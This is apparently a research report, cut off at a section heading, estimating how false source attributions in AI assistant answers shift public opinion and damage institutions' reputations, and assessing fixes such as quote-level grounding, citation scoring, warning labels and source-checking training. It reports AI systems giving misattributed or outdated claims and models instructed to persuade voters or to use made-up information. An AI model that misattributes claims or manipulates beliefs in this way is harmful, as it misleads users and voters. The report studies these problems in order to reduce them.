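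Most answers contain no false attribution, which makes the effect hard to detect. If one answer in ten contains one, and each such error raises belief by 0.15 SD, the average difference between the two halves is only 0.015 SD. Detecting that would take about 70,000 people per group, each rating one claim. If the software also ran silently for the other half, researchers could limit the comparison to answers in which it found an error. They would then need about 700 people per group, but the result would cover only the kinds of error the software can detect. The operator would also have to ask users what they believe, because clicks and follow-up questions are poor measures of belief.

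Chat logs can't measure the effect on belief. A user who asks a follow-up question may be doubtful or just curious, and users whose answers name institutions may have asked different questions from other users. But with users' consent and their personal details removed, researchers could use logs to find false attributions that AI systems actually made and test them in the survey experiment. They could also count how many statements a typical answer credits to a named institution, which existing audits did not do.

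## How far could false attributions shift public opinion?

Ordinary false attributions in AI answers probably move average opinion on a topic by about two hundredths of a point on a 100-point scale, which is too little for a normal poll to detect. A single false statement that every assistant repeats just before a vote could move it by about a quarter of a point. Both figures come from multiplying five rough estimates. The least certain is how consistently the errors push people in the same direction.

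### The formula and three cases

The estimate multiplies the share of people who see a false attribution by how much it changes their beliefs:

average shift = e × m × b × δ × r

| Input | Meaning | Scattered errors | High exposure, errors all one way | One false statement before a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of adults who see an AI answer on the topic | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| m | Share of those answers with a relevant false attribution | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
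| b | Net direction of the errors, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| δ | Cue effect, in points on a 0–100 belief scale | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| r | Persistence, the share of the effect that remains | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average shift** | **Points on the belief scale** | **0.025** | **1.5** | **0.25** |

All fifteen inputs in this table are assumptions. In the first case, 200 of every 1,000 adults see an AI answer on the topic, and 20 of those 200 see a false attribution. It moves 15 of them five points towards a conclusion and the other five people five points away from it, so b is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. The net shift is 50 points towards the conclusion. Half of that fades, leaving 25 points, or an average of 0.025 points per adult across all 1,000.

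The cue effect includes only what the institution's name adds. The whole false answer had an effect of 15 points in the invented rent control example, so estimating its effect on public opinion means using 15 for δ, which triples the result.

Jennifer Allen and her co-authors made the same kind of calculation for vaccine posts on Facebook. According to MIT Sloan, they predicted how strongly each of 13,206 widely viewed links would discourage vaccination and multiplied each prediction by the number of users who saw the link. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view. But sceptical posts without a flag reduced intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total, because far more people saw them. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that one *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died after a vaccination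 had over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined. False attributions may follow the same pattern, since overstated summaries are less blatant than invented documents but now much more common.

### How many people see AI answers?

Surveys before the American midterm elections of November 2026 give quite different figures for e. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

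Three weeks later, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% were, although about half of American adults use chatbots for something. AP-NORC's figure is higher, probably because its poll counted people who planned to use AI as well as those already using it, and asked about AI in general.

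International use of chatbots for news is also low. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. In the youngest age group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States.

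These figures leave out many of the 60% or so of Americans who read the AI summaries above search results. Google restricts the summaries on breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events. So e could be well above 0.2 over a few months for a broad topic such as inflation, but it is probably below 0.05 for one question about one ballot measure.

### How long does the effect last?

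The best experiment on how long shifts in opinion last tested party cues. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, asked Americans about five policies: a sales tax on online purchases, pensions for retired government workers, an audit of the Federal Reserve, foreign aid and single-payer healthcare. For each policy, participants had a 50% chance of also seeing Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's positions. These were their real positions, and they disagreed on all five policies.

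Learning the leaders' positions moved participants' opinions towards their own side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, the researchers invited everyone back and asked about the same policies without the cues. Of the 854 people who had finished the first survey, 773 finished the second. About half the effect remained (persistence ratio 0.48, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.84).

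The researchers asked a random group for their opinions only in the second survey, to test whether people were just repeating answers they remembered from the first. The cue's effect on this group was at least as large as on people asked both times, though they had no earlier answer to remember. This matters for AI answers because nobody asks ordinary readers to rate a claim right after reading it.

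Several features of the experiment may make 0.48 too high for a typical false attribution. The researchers chose policies on which party cues had worked well before, and they showed photographs of two very famous politicians. People who saw no cue on foreign aid were also more likely to drop out, although leaving that policy out barely changed the result.

Three days is also a short time. Tappin and Hewitt know of only one other experiment of this kind, in which Alexander Coppock found that an initial effect of 0.13 SD had disappeared after ten days. The two results are compatible, because an effect that halved every three days would shrink to about a tenth of its original size after ten, and a tenth of 0.13 SD is too small to detect.

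Credibility cues on facts differ from party cues on policy, and the evidence on them is older and thinner. In the 1951 Yale experiment, trusted sources had lost their entire persuasive advantage over distrusted ones after four weeks. A persistence of about 0.5 is therefore reasonable for the first few days, but it could be close to zero after a month.

#### When people forget the source

The sleeper effect occurs when people receive a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, and are more persuaded later than they were at first. The usual explanation is that they remember the claim but forget its source or no longer connect the two. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín's review of the experiments, found this increase in persuasion when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger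 among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message.

A trusted name, by contrast, gives readers a reason to believe the claim, so forgetting the name should lower their belief. If the statistics office's name raised belief from 50 to 55, belief should drift back towards 50 as readers forget the name. Any effect of the claim itself may last.

A false attribution could become more harmful over time if readers who distrust the assistant forget that the claim came from it. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, though 44% of those who use them for news do. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly cites the statistics office for a claim that rents rose by 14%, and a sceptical reader dismisses the claim because it came from ChatGPT. If a month later she remembers the figure and the statistics office but forgets ChatGPT, the error will influence her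 more than it did on the first day.

*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* reports a similar effect in three experiments. Weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time if people had paid attention to the source instead of the arguments. These people seem to have forgotten how poor the arguments were and reconstructed their opinions from the source. In those conditions, r would be greater than 1. An AI answer that offers an institution's name and little else might meet those conditions, but only if readers notice the name, and many probably don't.

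### The three cases with better numbers

Evidence can replace about half of the assumptions. The audits suggest that roughly 10% of answers contain a false attribution (range 5% to 20%). A source cue in an AI answer probably shifts opinion by about 0.15 standard deviations (range 0.05 to 0.3). If one standard deviation is 25 points, the shift is 3.75 points (range 1.25 to 7.5).

| Input | Scattered errors | High exposure, errors all one way | One false statement before a vote |
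|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.21 (AP-NORC) | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.08 (Pew) |
| m | 0.10 (audits) | 0.20 (top of the range) | 1 (assumed) |
| b | 0.5 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| δ | 3.75 (experiments) | 7.5 (top of the range) | 3.75 (experiments) |
| r | 0.48 (Tappin and Hewitt) | 0.84 (top of their interval) | 1 (assumed) |
| **Average shift** | **0.02** | **0.63** | **0.30** |

The second case falls by more than half because its original error rate and cue effect were both higher than the evidence supports. Even 0.63 points requires four of the five inputs to be at or near their highest plausible values and half of all adults to see an AI answer on the same topic. The third case rises slightly, but 8% is the share of adults who used chatbots for *any* information about the elections, and far fewer would ask the question that produces the false statement.

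The sourced values also do not match the inputs perfectly. The 10% error rate, for example, covers any serious false attribution in an answer, including those unrelated to the opinion in question. In an answer about rent control, citing the wrong office for the date of a law would count towards the 10% but change nobody's view of the policy. The error rate in the first case is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

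### Which input matters most?

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest range of plausible values matter most. The next table starts from the scattered case, where the shift is 0.02 points, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| e, exposure | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| m, error rate | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.009 to 0.038 |
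| b, net direction | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.038 |
| δ, cue effect | 1.25 to 7.5 | 0.006 to 0.038 |
| r, persistence | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.004 to 0.033 |

No single change to the inputs raises the shift above 0.05 points. The direction of the errors is the only input that can reduce the shift to zero, and a negative value would reverse it. It is also the only input with no data, because none of the audits recorded which side of an argument each false attribution helped.

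If errors were independent and equally likely to help either side, b would be almost zero. With 10,000 such errors, chance would rarely push b beyond 0.02 in either direction, and the shift in the scattered case would be less than a thousandth of a point. A b as high as 0.5 would require a systematic cause, such as a bias in the model, a slant in the pages it retrieves or a deliberate campaign.

But errors in AI answers are often not independent, because millions of people ask a few models similar questions. Five of the six models tested in June 2026 gave Arizona voters the same outdated deadline. Errors may cancel across all the questions on a topic, but on that question nearly every answer was wrong in the same direction, so m and b were both close to 1. This is why the third case produces a much larger shift than the first from fewer readers.

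The formula works best for institutions that most people trust, because attributing a claim to a political party can move some people toward it and others away from it, leaving average opinion unchanged even if b is 1.

### Compared with a persuasive conversation

An AI system instructed to persuade people changes their opinions much more than a source's name in an answer does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a particular position. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. With GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

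In a comparison closer to an ordinary AI answer, some participants in the same study only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, or about three to three and a half points, which implies that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points. That is roughly twice the 3.75 points added by a false attribution, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the seven points measure support for a policy and the 3.75 points measure belief in a claim.

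The study also gives a rough idea of how much one claim contributes to an attitude. The models were more persuasive when they included more facts, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in agreement. If a false attribution works like one more supporting fact, it should move policy opinion by a fraction of a point. The 0.30 figure is an average across styles of persuasion, so a striking claim attributed to a trusted institution could have a larger effect.

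Fabrication also gave the models no obvious advantage. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

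Newer systems are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models shifted British participants' views by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters who had prepared and could earn cash bonuses. The models' advantage seems to come from volume, as they wrote an average of 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers did.

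Anyone who wants to change opinions with AI would therefore gain more from a long conversation than from one false attribution, and could use both. But false attributions would reach people more easily. Participants in the 2025 study received a fixed fee and talked for nine minutes on average, and the researchers doubt that many people would do so outside a survey. Readers can see a false attribution by glancing at an answer they had already asked for. Assuming 1% of adults had one persuasive conversation on a topic, average opinion would shift by 0.09 points at first and about 0.04 points after a month, which is still more than the 0.02 points from scattered false attributions after three days.

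### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each reader as seeing one answer. Someone who reads ten answers on a topic, each with a 10% chance of containing a false attribution, has a 65% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Different errors may contradict each other, but belief in a repeated error should grow, because people tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies of this tendency in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

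That is more than twice the likely effect of a trusted name in an AI answer. Participants mostly judged statements whose truth they were unlikely to know, and people ask AI assistants about many claims of this kind. Repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. It is less clear how the effect of repetition changes as people forget. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes one theory in which people forget where they first met a statement and credit it to a better source, so the effect should grow with time. Rival theories predict that it will shrink.

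People also pass on what they read. Exposure to a false attribution would double if every reader repeated it to one other person, but would rise by only a tenth if one in ten did. Participants in the BBC experiment were reluctant to share the messages they saw, which suggests that private sharing adds little. A journalist, teacher or politician who repeats an AI answer can reach many more people. They may also keep the institution's name but drop any sign that the answer came from an AI system. If they publish it online, assistants may later retrieve that page as a source.

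An average also hides large effects on small groups. Suppose one Arizona voter in 1,000 has a signature problem, and half of those voters rely on the wrong deadline and lose their vote. Then 0.05% of votes would be lost, but the formula would show no shift in opinion. The effect can also be much larger than average for groups that depend more on chatbots, such as young adults, or that see more errors, such as Spanish speakers in the United States.

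Other omissions make the result too high. The formula treats the people who see AI answers as typical, but the Reuters Institute found that 19% of people extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Interested people tend to know more and have firmer views, and source names persuade such people less. The formula also leaves out other sources of information. Someone who reads an error in an AI answer may later hear the correct figure on the radio.

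### How much should a small average worry anyone?

An average shift of a quarter of a point can mean that many people change their minds. In the original version of the third case, 5% of adults each become five points more confident in a false claim. If their confidence was normally distributed around 50, with an SD of 25 points, about 8% of them would go from thinking the claim is probably false to thinking it is probably true. That is 0.4% of all adults, or 200,000 people in an electorate of 50 million, which is more than the margin in some elections.

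Exposure to false attributions is also likely to increase. Weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six countries between 2024 and 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. As more people get answers from the same few models, a mistake in one of them reaches more people at once. A newspaper's error reaches its own readers, and rival papers usually don't repeat it word for word. Someone trying to deceive people could also time a false statement to appear just before a vote.

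However, most of those 200,000 people were already close to undecided about the claim. Moving from 48 to 53 is a small change in belief, and a belief about one fact rarely decides a vote. If one in 20 of these people voted differently as a result (again an assumption), the error would change 10,000 votes, or 0.02% of the electorate. Even that would require every assistant to give the same false answer and nobody to correct it, and journalists and rival campaigns have good reason to look for such an error in the last days before a vote.

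The small estimates are more convincing for ordinary errors. They stay small under any plausible change to a single input. A survey of 2,140 people, the size of AP-NORC's, can measure average belief on a 100-point scale only to within about a point in either direction, so a shift of 0.02 points would be undetectable, and it would probably have no consequences. The alarming estimates are more convincing for a shared error on a narrow question that people ask shortly before they act, because the effect has little time to fade and no opposite error offsets it.

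### Damage to the institution's reputation

A false attribution can harm the institution it names even if it changes nobody's mind about the claim. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that in BBC audience research published in October 2025, people of all ages held the source named in an AI summary at least partly responsible for the summary's errors. Many also expected publishers and regulators to step in when summaries went wrong. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* surveyed 2,000 British adults in 2025 about AI in the media more generally. It found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

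These surveys record whom people say they blame. Measuring how much trust a broadcaster loses when someone finds an actual error attributed to it would take an experiment.

Readers can lose trust in an institution because they notice a false attribution and blame the institution for it, or because they believe the attribution and dislike what they think the institution said. When Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, a supporter of Orbán might have concluded that SVT was biased, without suspecting a mistake.

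When readers notice errors, the damage to a source's reputation doesn't cancel out as shifts in opinion do. If one answer makes a statistics office seem to favour rent control and another makes it seem to oppose it, the average effect on views of rent control may be zero, but both errors can make the office look unreliable. The estimate for reputation therefore leaves out b. Suppose 21% of adults see an AI answer on a topic, 10% of the answers contain a false attribution to the same broadcaster, one in ten readers of those answers notices the error, and each reader who notices trusts the broadcaster five points less. Average trust falls by 0.21 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 5, or about 0.01 points. The 21% comes from a survey and the 10% from audits, though the audits did not find that all the errors named one institution. The other two values are assumptions.

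The loss of trust from one topic is tiny, but assistants name large broadcasters in answers on hundreds of topics. If the losses added up without fading, 100 topics would lower trust in a broadcaster by one point.

It is uncertain how many readers notice errors. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 9% of people in 27 countries used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That would be nearly half of chatbot news users, a far higher share than in experiments that recorded actual clicks. The institute warns that people may misreport their behaviour. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source. Readers who blame the cited institution are more likely to be those who never open the page and learn elsewhere that the claim is false.

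## Can exact quotations, labels and corrections reduce the effect?

Exact quotations can probably prevent many false attributions, but only if software also checks who said the quoted words and whether they support the claim. The best current models copy text almost perfectly. But in a 2026 test of fourteen models, none backed more than 78% of its claims with quotations that fully supported them. Labels and corrections do less once an error has reached readers. Most were designed for unreliable sources, but false attributions usually name a reliable source.

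### How quote-level grounding works

Quote-level grounding is a rule that an assistant may credit a statement to an institution only if it can quote a supporting passage from that institution word for word. Software and readers can then check the passage.

Suppose a health agency's web page reads: "Posts on social media claim that the new flu vaccine causes hair loss. This is false." An assistant drafts the sentence "According to the health agency, the new flu vaccine causes hair loss." The table shows what happens to that sentence at each step of the procedure.

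| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Divides the draft into single claims and notes who gets the credit for each | One claim, credited to the health agency |
| 2. Find | Looks for a relevant passage on the agency's site | Finds the page about the rumour |
| 3. Copy | Copies the exact words | "the new flu vaccine causes hair loss" |
| 4. Match | Compares the copied words with a stored copy of the page | Pass: all seven words match |
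| 5. Identify the speaker | Works out whose statement it is | Fail: it comes from social media users |
| 6. Test support | Reads the surrounding text and judges whether the passage supports the claim | Fail: the next sentence denies it |
| 7. Show or drop | Shows the quotation if it passed every test, and otherwise rewrites the sentence or removes the attribution | Rewrites it to report the agency's denial |

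A system that stopped at step 4 would approve the sentence, and so would a system that only compared the claim with the quotation, since the two are identical. Removing the agency's name would not be enough, because readers would still see the claim that the vaccine causes hair loss.

Step 4 is the only one that needs no judgement. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which used this kind of matching on aviation safety reports, points out that a match shows where the words came from but not whether they support the claim. Matching still involves some choices. Most systems ignore differences in capital letters and punctuation, and some allow an ellipsis within a quotation, which could hide the word "not". The stored copy should carry a date because the web page may later change.

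### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined both so that software could calculate them.

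A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and its cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise. A citation scores 1 for precision if its statement scored 1 for recall and either the citation supports the statement by itself or the statement's other citations don't support it without this one.

Take an answer about rents with five statements and six citations, labelled A to F.

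| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rose by 8% last year | A | Yes | 1 | A: 1 |
| Rents rose faster than wages | B, C | Yes, but only together: B covers rents and C covers wages | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| The city has 40,000 rented homes | D, E | D does; E is about another city | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
| Rent control reduced building | F | No: F reports a fall in building but gives no cause | 0 | F: 0 |
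| Most tenants are under 40 | None | No | 0 | None |

Recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The unsupported claim about rent control lowers both scores. The statement about tenants lowers only recall, even though it could not mislead anyone about its source. Precision is therefore the better guide to false attributions, but an assistant can raise it by citing less. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), one method scored 100% for precision on a fact-checking test but only 27% for coverage.

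The length of the cited passage also matters. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages, which would normally include the agency's denial in the hair-loss example. A seven-word quotation is quicker to read but leaves the denial out. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that even whole-sentence citations can omit something readers need to verify a claim. They proposed training systems to select the shortest text that is still sufficient.

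### From GopherCite to developers' tools

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to follow each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google. When the model wrote a quotation, software restricted it to sequences of words that appeared on the page. Without that restriction, the model copied the text exactly only about 75% of the time after the first stage of training.

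Human raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. Those figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system did not answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest. Menick and colleagues (2022) also found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, so an exact quotation could still mislead, for much the same reason as in the hair-loss example.

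A year later, Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a set of questions with automatic scoring that made systems easier to compare. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT scored 74% for recall and 73% for precision when it wrote its answer from the passages it cited. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, both scores fell to 27%.

Adding citations to a finished answer works better if the model wrote the answer from the passages being cited. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a small model trained only to add citations to finished answers. On the ALCE benchmark, its citations had higher precision than those of the much larger Llama model that wrote the answers (66% against 58%), but lower recall (55% against 61%).

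More recent systems check the draft before anyone sees it. *VeriCite* (Qian and Fan, 2025) describes a system that writes a first answer, tests each claim against the sources, extracts the useful evidence and then writes a final version. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests a format that puts the source and its exact words after every claim. One version, like GopherCite, restricts what the model can write so that the quotation has to be verbatim.

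Anthropic now sells developers a tool, *Citations*, that does part of this procedure. Software divides the supplied documents into sentences, Claude indicates which sentences it is relying on, and the software copies out the text. Claude never retypes the quotation, so it can't alter the wording. The programmer Simon Willison traces the approach to a pattern Matt Yeung called "deterministic quoting", which was difficult to build by hand.

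The tool guarantees that a citation points to real text in a supplied document, but not that the text supports the claim. Anthropic says that in its own tests the tool had higher recall and precision than asking the model for quotations. The tool is cheap to use because developers pay for slightly more input but not for the quoted text. Speed may be a bigger problem. The methods compared in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* took about 3 to 17 seconds per answer, and a system that checks its draft and searches again would take longer.

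### Exact words, incomplete support

The most thorough recent test, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four American clinical guidelines. The researchers told each model to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotations were exact, and a language model judged whether they alone supported the whole claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims.

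| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims their quotations fully support | Claims with full support in the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Only some small models still have difficulty copying quotations accurately. Claude Opus 5 reproduced all 1,065 of its quotations accurately without any restriction on its output, but nearly two-thirds of its claims went further than the quotations beside them. For example, one claim was that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A reader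 would probably assume that the timing also came from the guideline.

Additions like this made up 87% of the shortfalls across all fourteen models. In another 9%, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for instance "must" where the guideline had "should". Only 2 of 7,049 claims contradicted their quotations.

The last column shows that most of these claims were not false attributions. When the researchers had a model search the guideline sections again, it found full support for many of the claims that had only partial support at first. The search skipped claims without a partly supporting quotation, so the figures in that column are minimums. Deleting every claim that its first quotation did not fully support would remove 63% of the claims in Opus 5's answers, even though the guidelines supported most of the deleted claims. An assistant would do better to search again and delete only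 the claims that still have no support.

Most of the models also improved when Zhang and colleagues told them that quotations must support every point in a sentence, though a gap remained. Models are likely to do worse in everyday use than in the table, because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew that the guidelines contained the answers.

#### What gets past the checks

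Selective quotation is the hardest failure to catch automatically. If a statistics office wrote that construction fell after rent control began but that the fall had started a year earlier, an assistant could quote the first half accurately and still mislead readers. A checker would have to read the whole passage and identify what the quotation left out.

Checkers also tend to accept a page because it is on the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a legal citation led to the wrong page of the right case. One prompt told them to look for the quoted words and to ask whether the cited page itself supported the claim. It improved their results on hard examples by 10 to 28 percentage points in one set of cases and 7 to 36 in another. The improvement was nearly as large for claims that contained no quotation, so the models were not just searching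 for matching words.

The matching test can miss a wrong speaker, so attribution to the speaker needs a separate check. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools for journalists, found that models presented the concerns of someone quoted in a news article as plain statements. Without the speaker's name, the newspaper looks like the source of the opinion. When Copilot credited a climate researcher's analysis to ZDF, a word-for-word quotation from ZDF's page would have passed the matching test despite the wrong attribution.

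Outdated pages, such as the 2023 article that Copilot cited on NATO's membership, can pass every test in the procedure. Showing the page's date beside the quotation would at least warn the reader. For voting rules or drug doses, the software could reject pages older than the latest change.

Software can't check a quotation against a paywalled article it can't open. An assistant could then use a licensed copy or drop the attribution, which would penalise publishers who charge for their work. Readers without a subscription couldn't check the context, so they would find a selective quotation especially hard to detect.

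Assistants that search at length and write reports also cite pages that don't support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited pages supported between 78% and 94% of claims, depending on the assistant, and a 2026 benchmark in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two used different tasks and scoring, so they don't show a decline. But *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when such systems searched more, their claims matched the cited pages less often. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so checking only those would have missed the problem.

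According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. There is also no dependable way to tell whether a model took a claim from the page it cites or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) presents a detector for this but reports that the detector is not accurate enough to use.

### Do quotations make readers' beliefs more accurate?

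Passages from a source seem to help people reject wrong answers, at least when they have been asked to check them. The best evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe*, in which 162 Americans judged whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

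| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 19 to 26%, see below | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, 1–7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. On that assumption, people with the full article accepted 26% of wrong answers. If they happened to see fewer wrong answers, the rate would be at the lower end of the range in the table.

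On these figures, people could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, and took 13 seconds less per answer. Unlike the explanations, the paragraphs did not significantly raise trust in the AI. People who saw the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people did best with the full article, though its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

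A quotation in an AI answer falls between those paragraphs and that explanation. The words come from the source, but the model chooses them to support what it has already written. If it chooses badly, the quotation may work more like the explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this. Every group in the experiment received some supporting information, so the results can't show how much the paragraphs helped compared with nothing.

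Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison for links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary assistant. Clickable sources made people rely more on its correct answers and less on its wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. This result is more encouraging than Li and Aral's, in which altering a link made almost no difference to trust. Participants in the Kim study were trying to answer a question correctly, which gave them a reason to open the links, and a real page could show them that the assistant's answer was wrong, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to rate what they read.

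Quotations probably improve accuracy among people who are trying to check an answer. For someone reading quickly, a quotation may be only another sign that the claim has a source, perhaps a stronger one than a link. That reader benefits mainly from the software removing errors before she sees the answer.

### Warnings and ratings

Highlighting doubtful text makes people more sceptical, but no one has shown that it makes them more discerning. In one version of their experiment, Li and Aral marked the model's low-confidence text in orange. In another, they also marked high-confidence text in green. Highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.157 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.13 SD, a larger change than the increase from links. Trust fell in both versions, but it fell further when only low-confidence text was marked.

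People who saw the highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so it doesn't seem to have prompted them to check. A model's confidence is also a poor guide to false attributions, because a model can have high confidence in a correct claim, such as that rents rose by 8%, and still credit the wrong office. A label that read "no matching passage found on this page" would address the attribution directly, and quote-level grounding would supply the information for it.

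Ratings of news outlets have a more basic limitation. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension now shows its reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A user who gets an answer based on TASS, the Russian state news agency, sees a score of 15 out of 100. NewsGuard sells the extension for $4.95 a month. It has also run its own news chatbot since June, so it competes with the assistants it tests.

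Reliability ratings for news outlets could help readers spot partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. But they cannot reveal a false attribution, because they assess the outlet, not the claim. If an assistant credits the BBC with a claim the BBC never reported, the BBC's high score appears next to that claim and may make it more convincing.

Evidence on whether credibility ratings change beliefs is mixed, even for unreliable outlets. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work, including a field experiment in which credibility badges did not affect belief in claims from low-quality sources. It also describes a simulated social network in which credibility scores helped people tell true posts from false ones.

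### Training people to check sources

Courses in source checking help moderately on average. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies and found that training improved people's assessment of sources by 0.42 standard deviations (*g*). Results varied widely, and the researchers expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17. This implies that roughly one programme in seven would have no effect or make people worse at assessing sources.

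The most effective method was lateral reading, which professional fact-checkers use. The reader leaves a page to find out what other sites report about its publisher, instead of studying the page itself for signs of quality. This works well against a lobby group with an impressive name, but it could backfire when the attribution is false. A reader who sees an invented figure attributed to the national statistics office and looks up the office will learn that it is reliable, and may then believe the figure more firmly.

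She needs a narrower skill, which is to open the cited page, search for the claim and see who made it. That would be easy to teach, and the training studies suggest that practice on the open internet would help. But those studies measured how well people assess sources when a task calls for it. Few users of AI answers open a source, so a course would also have to get them into the habit of doing so.

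### Corrections, and why discrediting the source fits badly

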